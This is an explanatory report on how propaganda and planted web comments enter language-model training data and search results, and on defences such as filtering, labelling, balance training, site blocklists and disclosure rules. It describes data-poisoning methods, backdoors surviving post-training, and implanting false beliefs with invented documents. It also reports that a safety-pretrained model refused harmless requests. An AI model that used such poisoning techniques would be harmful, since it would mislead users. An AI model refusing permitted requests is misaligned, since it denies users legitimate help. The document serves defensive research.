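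A government could use the same technique to delete criticism of itself. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that lists of keywords and domains can remove particular facts or events, and that trained classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. If the government publishes the filtered corpus, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing. Bergmanis and colleagues at least say which topics they deleted and why, so others can object.

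### Planted comments

Graf and colleagues propose three ways to keep planted comments from entering a corpus along with good articles. They haven't tested any of them, so the table gives the drawbacks and gaps one would expect from how each proposal works.

| Proposal | Likely cost | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Remove comments, or filter them separately from the article | Loss of useful corrections and explanations | Claims in articles, and comments the software mistakes for part of one |
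| Give less weight to pages that allow anonymous posting | Good articles lose influence because of their site's settings | Comments from accounts registered in bulk |
| Compare copies of a page over time and flag those with new comments | Storing and comparing several crawls, and many false alarms on active sites | Comments already there when the crawler first visits |

Filtering comments separately from the article looks the most promising, because the article's quality would no longer affect whether its comments are kept. But comments are short, so a classifier has little text to use, and a strict minimum length would also remove most honest comments.

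Developers could also delete part of a page instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on medical knowledge, as a stand-in for knowledge a developer might want to keep out of a model. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. For the largest models, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would. Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, but one-sided news uses the same words as any other news, so the method would probably work better on spam or insults than on propaganda.

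### Labelling text instead of deleting it

Labels would let a developer keep propaganda in the corpus without presenting it as ordinary information. The simplest label is the page's web address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put codes, such as the source's domain, before each document. Users could then influence the style of the output by putting a code in the prompt.

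There is some evidence that a model can learn from such labels which source to rely on. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment with two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that gave conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots. The training data also contained examples without a named source, most of which agreed with one outlet. After training, the model gave that outlet's answers.

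The model in that experiment learned which outlet agreed with the rest of its data. If state outlets dominate a topic, independent reporting will disagree with most of the data, and a model could learn in the same way to trust the state outlets. Labels would therefore help least in languages and on topics where one government controls the coverage.

Quality labels might avoid this problem, but the evidence so far covers only training speed. *Beyond URLs* (2025), a follow-up to *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that detailed quality or topic labels sped up training but coarse ones did not. A simple "reliable" or "unreliable" tag would be a coarse label.

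Even an explicit warning that a document is false may not stop a model from believing it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The model then used the false claim in related tasks and defended most such claims when challenged. Clear warnings in the documents weakened its belief but prevented it only for claims that blatantly contradicted basic knowledge. The invented documents made up half of the data in this final round of training, a far larger share than propaganda has in a web corpus.

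Developers can also rewrite harmful text to include a warning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) turned a page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They also tagged harmful passages, added examples of refusals, and steered the model away from text likely to need a tag. Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%, but the model also refused some harmless requests.

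A rewrite of propaganda could turn "Russian forces have liberated the village" into "Russia's defence ministry said that its forces had captured the village". That would keep the information and restore the source, but nobody has tested it on propaganda. The rewriting program would need information about where the story came from, and it could introduce its own errors or biases across billions of pages.

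### Post-training

In experiments by Graf and colleagues, ordinary post-training removed most of the effect of planted preferences. Developers would do this training anyway, and don't need to know what someone has planted. DFRLab says that once harmful content is in a model's weights, the only fix is to retrain the model from scratch. For planted preferences, that claim goes further than the evidence supports. But the models in the experiments were small, and some backdoors survive ordinary post-training.

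Other training can address political slant directly, whatever its cause. Phan and colleagues applied their method, political consistency training, to the open model Qwen3-14B with only about 1,000 prompts. For half of the prompts, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each political topic. Gemini then compared the model's answers with both on a scale from 1 to 5, and answers in the middle scored highest for balance.

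A model could earn that score by refusing to say anything useful, so the researchers multiply it by a score for helpfulness:

reward = balance × helpfulness.

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A perfectly balanced refusal scores 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0. If the scores were added, the refusal would get the same reward as a helpful but completely one-sided answer. For the other half of the prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness.

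The table compares the results with those of two commercial models. The last column comes from a separate public test of whether a model helps both political sides equally.

| Model | Consistent tone and framing | Helpfulness | Equal help for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
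| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |

Instructions alone didn't achieve this. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the models' tone became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

GPT-5.5 scored the final results instead of Gemini, so the model didn't score well simply by learning what Gemini rates highly. But Gemini's left-leaning and right-leaning answers still determine the midpoint. If the left-leaning answers are mild and the right-leaning ones extreme, the midpoint will lean right. The topics are also mostly American, and the tests cover single answers instead of long conversations.

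This training would be a poor defence against falsehoods, because an answer halfway between a true account of the Bucha massacre and Russia's denial would be partly false. Developers would have to use the training only for disagreements about values or emphasis.

### Blocking sites at question time

A developer can keep known propaganda sites out of a chatbot's search results without retraining the model. GDI proposes a shared exclusion list that it would keep updating, and tested the idea on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Listed sites turned up in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim was similar in both conditions (10 and 13 of 34).

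So the list worked technically, but the test was too small to show whether it improved the answers. Any benefit might be modest, because in a data void one remaining page can be enough to supply the claim, so blocking nine of ten copies may change nothing.

Propagandists can easily get around a list of blocked sites by registering a new domain, which is cheap. The list can include the new domain only after someone has noticed it, and a false story about a battle has most of its effect in the first few days. Propaganda republished on other sites is harder to deal with. Chatbots have cited Russian propaganda on VK and on an Azerbaijani website, and blocking either site would also remove everything else on it.

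A list of known propaganda stories would be harder to evade than a list of sites. The search system could look for passages that match known propaganda and treat all the copies as one source, whichever sites they appear on. Rewording would still defeat simple matching, and the system would need a large collection of propaganda to compare pages with.

Even when excluding unreliable sources works, it leaves a chatbot unable to warn users about them. GDI says that citing such sites isn't a problem as long as the chatbot names them and puts their claims in context. Of the two chatbots GDI tested, Claude questioned or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%. Naming unreliable sources and putting their claims in context may therefore help users more than excluding them.

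### Source labels and refusals

Naming a source helps only if the user or the model takes the source into account when judging the claim. Mistral sometimes named Russia's defence ministry as its source and still presented the capture of Volnoye as a fact. GDI also reports that 60% of searches now end without a click, so many users won't see a label that appears only when they open a link. The answer itself needs to include who is making the claim and whether anyone independent has confirmed it.

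Developers can also attach a reliability rating to each page before the model reads it, but models don't always use such ratings sensibly. In an experiment from *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt for a four-option question included a predictor's choice. It said the predictor was right 25% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. The model should ignore this choice, because the predictor is equally likely to pick D, for example, whether D is right (25%) or wrong (a third of 75%). Both models tested still moved substantially towards the predictor's choice. They did so even when the prompt said the predictor was never right, which should have ruled that option out.

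Ratings can also have too much influence. An attacker who can change a page's label could discredit a good source without touching its text. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tests for this problem by swapping "high" and "low" labels while leaving the evidence unchanged. It argues that the swap should affect how confident a model is and whether it searches further, but not whether it judges the claim true. This makes sense when a page contains evidence a reader can check, but when a page only asserts that an army took a village, the identity of the source is most of the evidence.

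The same paper mentions that a system could instead decline to answer when it finds only unreliable sources. This would have prevented many of the false answers in the GDI tests, but it would also withhold true reports that only those sources carry, and it wouldn't tell users who is spreading the claims. Claude's cautious answer about Volnoye avoided both problems.

### Platforms and publishers

Websites can stop some planted text before crawlers collect it. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so a change to its default settings could have a large effect. The researchers set up their own WordPress sites with anonymous commenting switched on, and automated tools could post without logging in. They recommend requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and flagging repetitive comments. If such measures halved the number of pages that accept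 an attacker's comments, getting 250 comments into a corpus would take about 380,000 random attempts instead of 190,000.

These measures would also reduce spam for human readers, which gives site owners a reason to adopt them. But people who need anonymity would lose a place to speak, and small sites may not have anyone to moderate comments. Like scoring the trustworthiness of a chatbot's users, the measures work best against a few accounts that post a lot. They don't stop propagandists who publish on their own sites.

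More coverage from reliable sources would help where chatbots are weakest. NewsGuard has seen answers improve once reliable pages about a hoax appear, which suggests that even a few articles can make a difference. The articles have to be in the right language and available to the chatbot's search system. They also take reporters' time, and no newsroom can prepare for every story someone might invent. A standing page on who controls each town near the front line might be more practical than an article denying each false claim of capture.

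When independent publishers block AI crawlers, they protect their income but increase state media's share of the training data. AI companies could pay for access, but they have little commercial reason to pay for local news in a small language.

### What developers have to disclose

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template, larger companies list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. That could reveal whether a major state broadcaster is in the data, but the small sites in a propaganda network could fall below the cut-off, and so could the company websites that carry copies of state articles.

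The other rules on training data mostly concern copyright. Developers must have a policy for respecting publishers' opt-outs, and under a code of practice from July 2025 they should avoid piracy sites and handle complaints. Neither the rules nor the code requires developers to measure propaganda in their training data or to report how their filters affect different groups or political views.

Bergmanis and colleagues refer to Article 53 when they describe their sources and filters, and they disclose much more than a list of domains. Outsiders can see which topics they removed and dispute the decision, but attackers can study the filters too. Graf and colleagues warn that developers who publish their data and tools make it easier to write text that passes the filters, though they say researchers still need to find out how much an attacker would gain.

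The largest developers reveal much less about their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe general types of data and ways to opt out. Companies say they remove duplicates and filter for quality or safety, but they don't usually publish the classifiers, the cut-offs or the list of blocked sites. As a result, DFRLab couldn't tell whether Meta had filtered out the Doppelgänger articles that Llama didn't reproduce.

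Outsiders can check a chatbot's answers, and its instructions if the company publishes them. They could confirm that Copilot had stopped citing Pravda sites and that Anthropic's even-handedness instructions made answers less helpful. But they can't check how much state media remains in a company's training data, or whether the company has ever compared models trained with and without that material.
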